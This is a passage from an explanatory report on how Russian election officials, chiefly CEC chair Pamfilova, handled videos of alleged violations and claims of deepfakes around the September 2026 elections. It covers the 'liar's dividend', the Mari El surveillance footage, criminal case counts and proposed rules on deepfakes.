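That second kind of mistake creates an opportunity for anyone embarrassed by a genuine recording. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this opportunity the "liar's dividend".

Doubts about videos of election violations are older than generative AI. After the presidential election of 4 March 2012, Russia's Investigative Committee opened a preliminary check into online videos of alleged violations. The heading of its announcement already described the videos as edited. Investigators were to establish where the videos had been filmed, who appeared in them and who had distributed them. Those were the right questions, but the announcement also referred to possible crimes by the people who had made and posted the videos, which could discourage honest witnesses from coming forward.

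No critic is known to have identified a recording from September 2026 that officials falsely dismissed as AI-generated. The Novaya Usman case most needs an independent check. The commission's judgement may have been right, but it asked the public to rely on that judgement without explaining it.

On 20 September Pamfilova discussed a social media report of ballot stuffing at polling station 343 in Azanovo, a village in Mari El. Communist representatives said that they had caught the act through the video surveillance system. According to the television station Channel Five, Pamfilova called the case outrageous in its brazenness. Three days earlier she had warned that intruders could make people in the surveillance broadcasts appear to do things they had not done, but she did not use that warning to cast doubt on this recording.

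The source of the footage probably made a difference. The Mari El recording came from the official system, so the commission could check it against its own copy. If a voter films the same act on a phone, the commission has no copy to compare, and an official can more easily claim that the clip is synthetic. This case shows that Pamfilova did not reject all video of violations, but it does not show how commissions treated footage from other cameras.

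The two cases involving Communists also show why officials have to check each video separately rather than judge it by the party behind it. A party activist helped spread the false story about Kamchatka, while party representatives in Mari El reported a violation that the commission's chair accepted.

### Prosecutions and proposals

Pamfilova said that by 19 September the authorities had opened 22 criminal cases connected with the elections. RT reported this figure next to her warning about deepfakes but did not link the two. Russian election crimes include obstructing voters and falsifying results, so the figure alone does not show whether any of the cases involved AI. It is also not a final total, because voting had not yet ended.

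The interior ministry's proposal of 24 September would not have applied to whoever recaptioned the Kamchatka video, because no AI was involved. The labelling rules that start in March 2027 would not have covered the video either.

Before the vote, the CEC said it would prepare changes to election law afterwards. To make a case for new rules on deepfakes, it would need to publish more than Pamfilova did at her briefings: how many of the false videos people made or altered with AI, how many people saw them, and how the commission judged each one. Dialog Regions' counts already provide part of the method. Outside researchers would also need the videos, including those the commission rejected as forgeries, to check whether any were real.
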